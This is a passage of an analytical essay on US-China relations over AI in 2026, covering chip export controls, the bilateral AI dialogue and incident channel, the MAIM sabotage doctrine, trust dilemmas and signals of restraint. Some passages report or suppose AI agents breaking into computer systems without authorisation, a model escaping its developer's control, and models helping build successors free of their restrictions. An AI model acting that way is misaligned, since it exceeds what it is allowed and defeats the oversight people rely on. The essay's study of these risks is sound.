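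Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a license to send these chips to five countries, among them Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing said Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage it had caused.

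Export controls reveal more about American aims than speeches do, because the United States gives up sales to impose them, but it is less clear which aim they reveal. A government would restrict chips whether it wanted to hold China down for good or feared only what the Chinese military might do with them, because nobody can build a chip that trains hospital software but can't train weapons software. The exemption gives Beijing some reason for suspicion because it depends on who owns the data center, not on what the center does. An American official could answer that a licensing office can check ownership but not use.

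Trump's statements on selling AI chips to China leave his aims unclear. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said on November 20 that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling it none, but that China would then make its own. Earlier that week, he told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

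Beijing also has to judge which American officials' intentions matter. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials attribute the latest controls to divisions inside the administration. In her view, this gives them a reason to protect the relationship with the president and negotiate with the friendlier officials. But Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, takes a harder line on chips than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued the November rule. Lutnick has favored selling chips to China, while Bessent complained in November that Commerce was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips.

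Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, took a more hopeful view in Global Times. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, but Wu thought Trump's friendly tone in Shenzhen showed that domestic politics had not changed his basic approach to China. This judgment concerns only Trump, so Beijing can learn little from it about the president who takes office in January 2029.

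Chinese experts are also wary of Americans who want AI to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, speakers responded to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had called for a slower pace and said their companies had already held back some work. Gao Wen, who directs a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who leads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. His suspicion is reasonable, because an American company that leads the field would gain if its Chinese rivals paused. But a company that was truly frightened would make the same request, so this incentive does not show that the American executives were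 insincere.

### One agreement in two texts

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under Trump they returned to the subject alongside trade negotiations, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that Bessent said the Americans had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI safety incidents and would put it to the two presidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, added that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. The Americans thus left out the policy that Chinese commentators treat as the best evidence of American aims. On September 24, China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first dialogue on AI held within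 the trade talks, as Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports.

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Late on the evening of September 25, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council released the Chinese version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical apart from the name.

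| | White House text | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. When asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the American term, replying that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording."

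The different names probably do no harm as long as both governments mean all of AI, but they could cause trouble over incidents. If a Chinese company's ordinary software failed and shut down a port, an American official following the White House's usage would call that an "SI incident", but a Chinese official reading the English text might think the channel was only for the most advanced systems.

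### Trump's account of Xi

After talks with Xi, Trump wrote on his social media platform that Xi, "like almost everyone else," had seemed to like the name "super intelligence" better than artificial intelligence. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Trump repeated the claim in November.

Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give great weight to what they see in private meetings, and this is a small, recent example. Trump may have read Xi's reaction correctly, but a guest on a state visit has good reason to go along with his host's favorite word, whatever he plans to do with the technology. Agreeing required no concession from Xi, and his ministry's written reply did not commit China to anything.

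According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

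The Chinese account is more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention guardrails.

Bessent gave a third version on television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower pledge that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts. An unwritten pledge is easier to deny, and neither army could check whether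 the other was keeping it. It may be useful to Washington as evidence mainly if Beijing publicly contradicts Bessent.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because a lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement. A Chinese official who heard both remarks would learn that the Americans wanted to cooperate on accidents and keep their advantage in everything else, as Bessent had also said in New York ten days earlier.

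### What the incident channel could reveal

Neither government has explained which incidents it would report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without authorization. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and said that any incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

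Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Gong Ke, speaking from the Chinese side, similarly told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

Each side learns little about the other from setting up the channel, because even a hostile state would want to hear about accidents that might reach it. They would learn more from its use. If China warned the United States that an unreleased Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, it would also be admitting that the model existed and was capable of escaping. A government hiding a large lead would lose more by such an admission than one with little to hide, so a candid report would be some evidence of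 peaceful aims. Because reports can reveal capabilities, both governments also have a motive to stay silent, and Triolo therefore expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

If Beijing reported no serious AI incidents to Washington for a year, it would be hard to tell why. There might have been none, Chinese companies might not have told their government, or the government might have decided not to pass the news on. Chinese rules requiring companies to report incidents to the government would remove only the second possibility.

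### The November round

Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the next round of dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that he credited Trump with ordering the work.

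The plan to compare testing methods was the most concrete item on either side's list. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (November 24, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri likewise proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they compared methods, each government might learn how the other judges its own models, but not what those models can do.

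It is unclear whether the round took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of the summit records no AI session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave November 27 as the date both sides had confirmed. In December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear and that Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have met about AI in Shenzhen. Neither government had made any result public.

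McGuire suggested after September that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. A missed round would fit his view, but busy schedules would explain it equally well. The same officials were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths before a trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and preparing for another meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in December.

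## Whether AI capability alone is reason enough to act against a rival

Neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel would show Washington or Beijing how fast the other side's research is moving. Suppose one country's intelligence agency reports, with moderate confidence, that a leading laboratory in the other has doubled the speed of its AI research by handing more of the work to AI. In American usage, moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks strong corroboration. The agency has learned nothing new about what the rival wants, so its government must decide whether the doubling alone is reason enough to act, which could mean anything from a diplomatic question to sabotage.

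### A capabilities rule with a threshold

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted in 2025 that states will disable any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

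Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. Its rivals can foresee this, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the project had harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

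Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival's declared purpose makes no difference. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peace. This is close to Mearsheimer's view that nobody can rely on a rival's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also give a reason that would apply even to a state everyone trusted, which is that the developer might lose control of the system and endanger its allies too. A friendly neighbor's tanks do not pose this risk. If loss of control is a real possibility, capability can be dangerous without any hostile intention behind it, and the case for ignoring intentions is stronger for superintelligence than for any earlier weapon.

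Under MAIM, states therefore judge a rival by its capabilities alone, but only once it comes close to superintelligence. Before then, the rival can build ordinary AI without provoking sabotage. Mearsheimer, by contrast, thinks states should worry about every gain in a rival's power. In Singer's formula, MAIM amounts to setting intent at its maximum for any state close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja set the threshold at "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously rather than by assisting people. The original proposal's example is a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one. A rival that starts five months behind and works twice as fast as the leader would gain a month every month and catch up after five months. At ten times the leader's speed, it would gain nine months every month and catch up in about 17 days.

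By that standard, the government in the example should not sabotage anything, because people still run the rival's research. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the trigger more loosely, as a state's belief that a rival's project "poses an unacceptable risk." A nervous government could apply that phrase to a twofold speed-up if it expected a tenfold one to follow. Whether the same finding justifies sabotage therefore depends on how much risk a government will accept.

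### Whether anyone could see the line

The main objection is that outsiders may not know when a rival has reached the threshold. Jason Ross Arnold makes it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but Arnold notes that progress can also come from new algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less computing power than their American competitors.

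He also expects progress to come in bursts that leave little time for analysis, and the work to be spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. The spying needed to track this work would cause alarm, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal it. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its program look weaker than it is.

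A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design that really did put China ahead. Even a good intelligence agency could often make the first mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it examines rival laboratories on 100 occasions and recursive self-improvement is under way on 5 of them. It raises the alarm on 4 of those 5, but also wrongly on 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 23 alarms, or 17 percent, are correct. If a second, fully independent source that was just as accurate also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm was correct would rise to 46 percent, but finding such a source takes time. Most alarms will be wrong whenever recursive self-improvement is rarer than false alarms.

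Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line, since a government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting advanced AI development, argues in its post *Refining MAIM* (2025) that threats to sabotage a rival's AI program depend on outsiders being able to both monitor dangerous progress and interrupt it.

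Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems. Rivals with poor information would be tempted to strike early or by mistake even if no one had proposed MAIM, and the proposal at least adds discussions of red lines, gradual steps before serious sabotage, and verification. This is a fair answer if states would sabotage each other anyway. But if most governments would otherwise do nothing, a doctrine of acting at a threshold they can't see would cause some of the attacks it is meant to manage.

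They also think there would be time to react. They say most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months to years to produce superintelligence, though one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. Even months may be too short for an intelligence agency to become confident in its assessment. The United States took about four years to establish that there was no missile gap, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only 17 years after the ban on such weapons.

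Their third answer is that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. A vague threat can work there because a country whose power grid fails knows that something has happened to it, even if it hasn't said in advance how it would respond. In the AI case, the victim might not know that anything had happened, and then it couldn't tell that even a precise red line had been crossed.

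Hendrycks and Khoja then bring intentions back in, arguing that if a rival protects its AI program against sabotage and refuses transparency and negotiation despite growing pressure, other states will have confirmed its "belligerent intentions." But a frightened state or a company worried about theft would also protect its program. Refusing to negotiate is better evidence of hostility than building defenses, though earlier calculations suggest that it can also be weak evidence when most states refuse. A government that had set out to ignore intentions would end up inferring them from behavior common to peaceful and hostile states.

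It is also unclear how strongly the threat of sabotage would deter a rival. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and a third RAND researcher point out that a state that gives up its program loses it for certain, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. If sabotage would succeed 70 percent of the time, a state that cared only about its program would still prefer a 30 percent chance of keeping it to none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if the threat doesn't stop a rival, it can make the rival spend heavily on protection or choose safer methods, though this is a more modest benefit than deterrence.

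### Uncertainty as the danger

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She argues that this uncertainty will worsen the security dilemma and might lead a state to strike before it falls behind. She cites the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

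She concludes that moving quickly and openly to AGI could be safer than a long period of doubt. Governments could use the technology to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If several governments used similar methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a crisis. She expects each government to keep its own system, rather than share one under the United Nations, and to voluntarily adopt common ways of testing assumptions and presenting results.

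In the example, her argument counts against any sabotage. The danger comes less from the doubled speed than from the uncertainty expressed by "moderate confidence." A government that followed her argument would try to find out more about the rival and publish more about its own tests and computing, so that the rival had to guess less.

Kreps's argument assumes enough openness for governments to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. In the example, however, the rival has sped up its research in secret. Hidden acceleration would shorten the period before AGI while making that period harder to understand. Kreps acknowledges part of this difficulty. She writes that China might think secrecy would give it a first-mover advantage, and that a state that opened up alone could be worse off.

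The crises Kreps cites are also weaker evidence than they look. The Cuban missile crisis came about a year after American analysts learned from satellites how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. This better knowledge of Soviet capability didn't prevent the crisis, although the secret deployment to Cuba gave analysts something new to misjudge. In Korea, Acheson misjudged what China would do and how it saw American intentions. Clarity about capabilities would help, but these crises suggest that states can know a rival's strength and still misread its plans.

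Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who writes in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the problem because competitors skimp on safety. He notes that three leading AI companies say they may relax their safeguards if others do. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many experts now expect it within a decade. If those experts are right, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody hurries, so the case for hurrying to shorten it is much weaker.

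### What a nuclear-armed state still has to fear

A worst-case assumption requires some idea of what the worst case is. James Fearon complains that people who discuss AGI often assume it could do anything physics permits. If AGI could take over the minds of a rival's leaders, for instance, no precaution would help. The only sensible policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere at once, including one's own, since no government could be trusted with the result. He thinks a useful policy has to start from what AGI would probably be unable to do.

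He doubts above all that AI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defense. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at once. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The rival could add decoys cheaply, or choose routes by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict. If the state's missile defenses became excellent, the rival could deliver its weapons another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo partly for that reason.

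Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before it had nuclear weapons it would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it had an ally. Its arsenal now protects it from invasion by vastly richer states. So even if AGI made a rival's economy enormous, the rival couldn't safely invade or overthrow a nuclear-armed government. Fearon adds that when two nuclear powers clash, the outcome depends at least as much on which cares more about the issue as on which has the stronger army. A government would therefore need to judge what its rival wants, even if it knew exactly what weapons the rival had.

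His argument implies that a government should expect to lose less by waiting. Under the earlier rule for guarding or trusting, a government should act if the probability of a real threat exceeds *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*), where *L* is the loss from ignoring a real threat and *C* is the loss from acting against an imaginary one. For simplicity, this leaves out the harm that sabotage would do even if the threat were real.

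In the example, suppose the probability that the rival has really doubled its speed is 0.6, and the probability that the doubling would produce a decisive lead is 0.5. On the worst-case assumption that the rival would certainly use that lead to do harm, the probability of a real threat is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| What a rival's decisive lead would mean | *L* | *C* | Act if the probability exceeds | Decision at 0.3 |
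|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival can disarm nuclear powers | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | Act |
| Nuclear deterrence still holds | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | Wait |

These invented numbers illustrate how Fearon could assume the worst about a rival's intentions and still advise against sabotage. He and Hendrycks disagree mainly about *L*.

Fearon's case is persuasive about invasion of a nuclear power but less reassuring about other threats. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack there. He expects states to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces, but admits that the speed of the response could matter. A rival that doubled or redoubled its research speed might invent new threats faster than others could adapt, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Fearon still has a good answer, which is that building factories,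 training soldiers and reorganizing armies takes time, so research might run twice as fast without the army learning to use its results any sooner.

Fearon also says that he has no considered view on whether AI might become a threat in its own right. Nuclear retaliation deters governments, but it is far from clear that it would deter a system its developer couldn't control. The best defense of MAIM against Fearon would rely on that danger. But the danger would give a state more reason to act on evidence that a rival's safeguards were poor than on evidence that its research had sped up.

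### Acting on a capability that does not exist

Governments might still attack even if Fearon is right, because they might not believe him. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, thinks an AI race is most likely to lead to war through a preventive attack, in which one state tries to stop another's real or imagined progress. Leaders' expectations of the technology matter more for this than what it can do. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that mostly didn't exist, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

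Mueller describes what leaders are likely to do and Fearon mostly what they ought to fear, so both can be right. Together, their points make the example more worrying. The agency's finding could come from an honest source who misunderstood a company's boast. If it reached a leader who already feared the rival, its "moderate confidence" rating might be left out of the discussion, as caveats were before the Iraq war. Leaders also pay attention to evidence selectively. Those Yarhi-Milo studied drew different conclusions from the same evidence, and a vivid warning about a machine that improves itself would probably impress them more than Fearon's list of submarines and decoys.

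Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would act against a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might fail, and it is hard to picture either the United States or China risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They add that states might still take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba, if they became convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis.

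On this evidence, open war over a reported doubling seems unlikely. Smaller, deniable actions are more plausible, and Mueller thinks they are the hardest to deter. A state that expects to escape blame has little reason to fear retaliation. Fearon notes that when a military system fails, its owner can't always tell whether an enemy or its own engineers caused the failure. Similarly, a laboratory that already expected sabotage could mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack.

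Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks: protecting the program so that an attack would fail, threatening to punish an attacker, and reassuring rivals so they see less need to attack. These can conflict, since leaving a program exposed to reassure a rival also makes it easier to attack. But he thinks most protective measures do little to threaten anyone, because spare data centers and better locks can't harm another country. Hendrycks and Khoja take nearly the opposite view of these measures.

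Mueller's view is more convincing for backup systems and security against theft. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing if a state hides and fortifies its most advanced project while refusing all discussion, because those steps would help it finish a bid for dominance.

Under Mueller's approach, a government that receives the agency's finding should not try something small and secret unless it is confident that it would be worthwhile and is ready for exposure. He also warns the leading country against exaggerating what AGI will do, because a nervous rival may believe the exaggeration. American companies have a strong reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Trump's boast at the APEC summit could do similar harm if a Chinese analyst familiar with MAIM took it to mean that the United States was near the line.

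Mueller allows that, instead of trying to stop American progress, China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, learn from it and put the technology to use more effectively. A government with that plan would have more interest in spying than in sabotage. Estimates of either side's research speed would not show whether China had such a plan, because that is a question about intentions.

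### Racing because the other side might

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence: it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, understand this, and want above all to survive. They argue that on those assumptions racing is a serious mistake. Rivals would have reason to attack the leading project, a hurried developer would be more likely to lose control of the system, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions, including American democracy. If superintelligence were not powerful enough to create these dangers, there would also be less reason to race for it.

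Katzke and Futerman think states pursuing superintelligence face a "trust dilemma," in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
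| The state races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. On these figures, a state needs only slight trust in its rival, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that checks on a rival would not have to be perfect.

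In another illustration, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead, because that is the smaller risk. If it put the chance that China would build one at 5 percent, it would stop. The two cases differ only in what the United States thinks China would do, not in either country's capability.

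On this account, the government in the example should ask whether the rival's doubled speed means that it has decided to race for superintelligence. Suppose the agency is right about the doubling, and a racing rival is twice as likely to speed up this way as one that isn't racing. A government that had put the chance of restraint at 50 percent would lower it to 33 percent, still far above the 11 percent threshold, and should hold back. Given the same evidence about capability, a government that had started at 15 percent would fall to about 8 percent and should race.

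Even the second government has grounds for racing, but this table alone does not give it grounds for sabotage. Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, expect some states to attack a project that threatened their survival, but unlike him they treat that prospect as a reason for both sides to stop. They also think a state could not keep such a project secret, because rivals would notice its data centers, its power use and what its researchers were doing. That is likely for a large new project, but outsiders might notice much less if a laboratory doubled its speed using the same chips.

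The model works only for states that mainly want security. A state that wants to dominate might value being the sole owner of superintelligence at 12 rather than 2. It would then race whatever it expected its rival to do, as Kydd's hostile type exploits a partner that cooperates. A government has to judge whether its rival is that kind of state and, if it isn't, whether the rival believes that others will hold back, and it can't learn either from the rival's capability.

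Beijing has more reason to doubt its rival's restraint than Washington does. Washington called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*, so Chinese officials could reasonably put the chance of American restraint below 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general lead in technology, which they think the United States can pursue safely, from a race to superintelligence, but the White House's use of "super intelligence" for all AI makes that distinction harder to see from abroad. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence, so a report that a Chinese laboratory had doubled its speed would be weak grounds for concluding that China had joined the race. If American officials drew that conclusion and sped up in response, they would give China more reason to join.

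## Whether restraint in AI can show a rival's intentions

A government can show restraint to try to calm a rival that fears its AI program, for example by slowing a project, accepting limits on it or letting outsiders inspect it. As with arms treaties, the rival learns about the government's intentions only if a hostile state would have been less willing to do the same. In AI, the rival must also decide whether the restraint is the government's or a company's, because companies build the models and their aims may differ from their government's.

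### Four kinds of signal

A 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) appears to be the first full account of costly signals in AI. It starts with Fearon's two kinds, tied hands and sunk costs, and adds two that the political scientist Kai Quek had described. A state incurs installment costs later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base it has built to protect an ally. It incurs reducible costs immediately but recovers part of them if it acts as it said it would. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which lowers a state's losses if it carries out a threat to go to war.

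| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some recovered later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

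A rival could learn very little about a state's intentions from its investment in good testing facilities, because a hostile state would also pay for them to get weapons that work. Accounting for chips is more promising, since a state with a secret military project would have chips to hide, but only if the rival could check the accounts.

CSET warns that companies lead much of the innovation in AI, that they may think about costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their home country. Its case study on companies, one of three, describes how Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The researchers counted this delay as an installment cost. It was some evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a hurried race, but a foreign government could learn almost nothing from it about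 Washington's intentions.

### When the prize is very large

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much harder case, in which the United States alone acquires AI powerful enough to threaten its adversaries' survival. They say it is not at all clear that this will be possible. But an adversary that thought it was possible might attack first, so they ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use such an advantage against them. They call this commitment restraint, and the United States could make it without slowing its AI program.

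A signal of restraint sent today may reveal little about how the United States would behave once it was far stronger, and the officials who sent it may leave office or change their minds. Rosato raised similar doubts about all great powers, but a sudden gain in power would make both problems worse.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this makes most signals uninformative. Suppose a rival will attack unless the United States reassures it, and the United States would lose 20 in the attack. Dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to send a signal that prevented the attack. The aggressive government would accept a loss of up to 120, because it would avoid the attack and also have a chance to dominate the rival.

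An aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained one was willing to pay. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason. In Kydd's model, a hostile state that cooperates early gives up a chance to exploit its partner, but here it gives up nothing by waiting, and the cost difference favors the hostile state.

With tied hands, the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is 60, the aggressive government still gains 40 by breaking the promise, but if the penalty is more than 100, it keeps the promise. Both governments would make a promise that strong, so the rival would be safe but wouldn't learn which one it faced.

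Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be so large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and a dominant country could ignore other governments' anger. They concede that their proposed near-term measures would probably not fully reassure adversaries who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them.

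Real adversaries are less certain, which makes the task easier. In the previous section's example, a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent assumed that its rival would certainly abuse a decisive lead. It acted because the 0.3 chance of a real threat exceeded its threshold of 0.09. If a signal persuaded it that the chance of abuse was below about 30 percent, the chance of a real threat would fall below 0.09 and it should wait. A signal can therefore be useful even if it leaves considerable doubt. If the adversary expects to catch up, the signal may also need to hold for only a few years.

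### Two objections and a list of measures

Patell and Guest answer the objection that they focus on the American government when companies are building the AI. They reply that the government can buy what the companies build, that the government and the companies may grow closer, and that adversaries may assume close links even where few exist. After Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surpassed human players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

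The other objection is that the United States shouldn't make concessions to adversaries. Proponents of restraint answer that it benefits America itself, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if America won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. This is a good answer for a government that doesn't want to dominate its rivals, but a government that values that option would give up much more by accepting restraint. A rival might therefore learn something about a government's intentions from seeing it accept restraint.

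They then propose a range of measures, and call the last three speculative.

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives some evidence of aims and shows when they change | Mostly cheap talk |
| Rules on respecting sovereignty in the documents that set a model's behavior | Models would refuse to help attack other states | Developers can't yet make models follow rules reliably |
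| Limits built into AI chips | AI systems would lack the most threatening abilities | General research could still produce new weapons |
| Senior officials with a record of restraint | Their careers suggest what they would do | Great power might change them |
| More oversight of secret weapons programs and first strikes | More people could object if leaders broke their word | Rivals may conclude that new weapons are coming |
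| Escrow | A third party would hold American assets and keep them if the United States broke its word | The assets may be worth less than dominance |
| "Active shields" | Weapons could fire only after an enemy attacked | Either side might trick the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | Key military or financial systems would lock after an American first strike | A false alarm could do great damage |

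Patell and Guest think any one near-term measure would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. Even a simple legal limit is hard to write. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and last a few hours, so it could meet neither condition.

Technical limits on one model also may not constrain the next, because AI systems help build their successors. A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help develop one that doesn't. Patell and Guest suggest requiring each model to pass its restrictions on to the next, but they warn that this would make the models harder to correct and could make bad rules as hard to remove as good ones.

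### What outsiders could check

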